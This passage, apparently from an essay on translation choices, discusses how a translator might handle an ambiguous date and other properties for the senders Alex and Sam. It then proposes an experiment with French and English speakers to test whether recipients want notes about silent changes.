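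A translator with a proper brief could do better, but as a default, the neutral French has the advantage that its mistakes wouldn't embarrass Sam.

The sources support these two solutions only in part. Nord and Gengo both recommend telling somebody how the translator has read an unclear text, and Vermeer translates the French will in two ways, which shows that the same ambiguity can call for different treatment. The wording, and the choice to copy the date as written for Alex but resolve it for Sam, are untested inferences.

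### How to test these defaults

Researchers could adapt Xiao and colleagues' design. They would need several hundred French speakers who read no English, and short English messages that each contain one of the properties in the table, such as a hedge, an insult, a distance in miles or an ambiguous date. Each participant would read some messages in a close translation, some with the property silently changed, and some with the same change and a note. Participants would then make a decision that depends on the property, as the museum visitors did with the pictures. For Sam's message, they would mark a day in a calendar.

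At the museum, visitors learned after every message whether they had chosen correctly, which may have made them more careful. In the new study, participants should get no feedback until the end. The researchers would then show them what the translator had changed and ask whether they would have wanted to know. Their answers would give figures for each property to replace Nord's supposition.

English speakers who read no French would form a separate group of senders. They would ask for a translation, receive a translation with a note, a question, or two labelled versions, and then forward a text to a French reader. The researchers would record whether the senders read the note before copying the French, and which day the French reader marked.

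If the defaults proposed here are right, people will mind a dropped hedge or a softened insult far more than a converted distance, and a note will lead more recipients to go to the office on the right day. If people mind unannounced conversions just as much, translators should announce those too. If most senders copy the French without reading the text around it, a note would not protect Alex, and the translator would have to ask about the date first.
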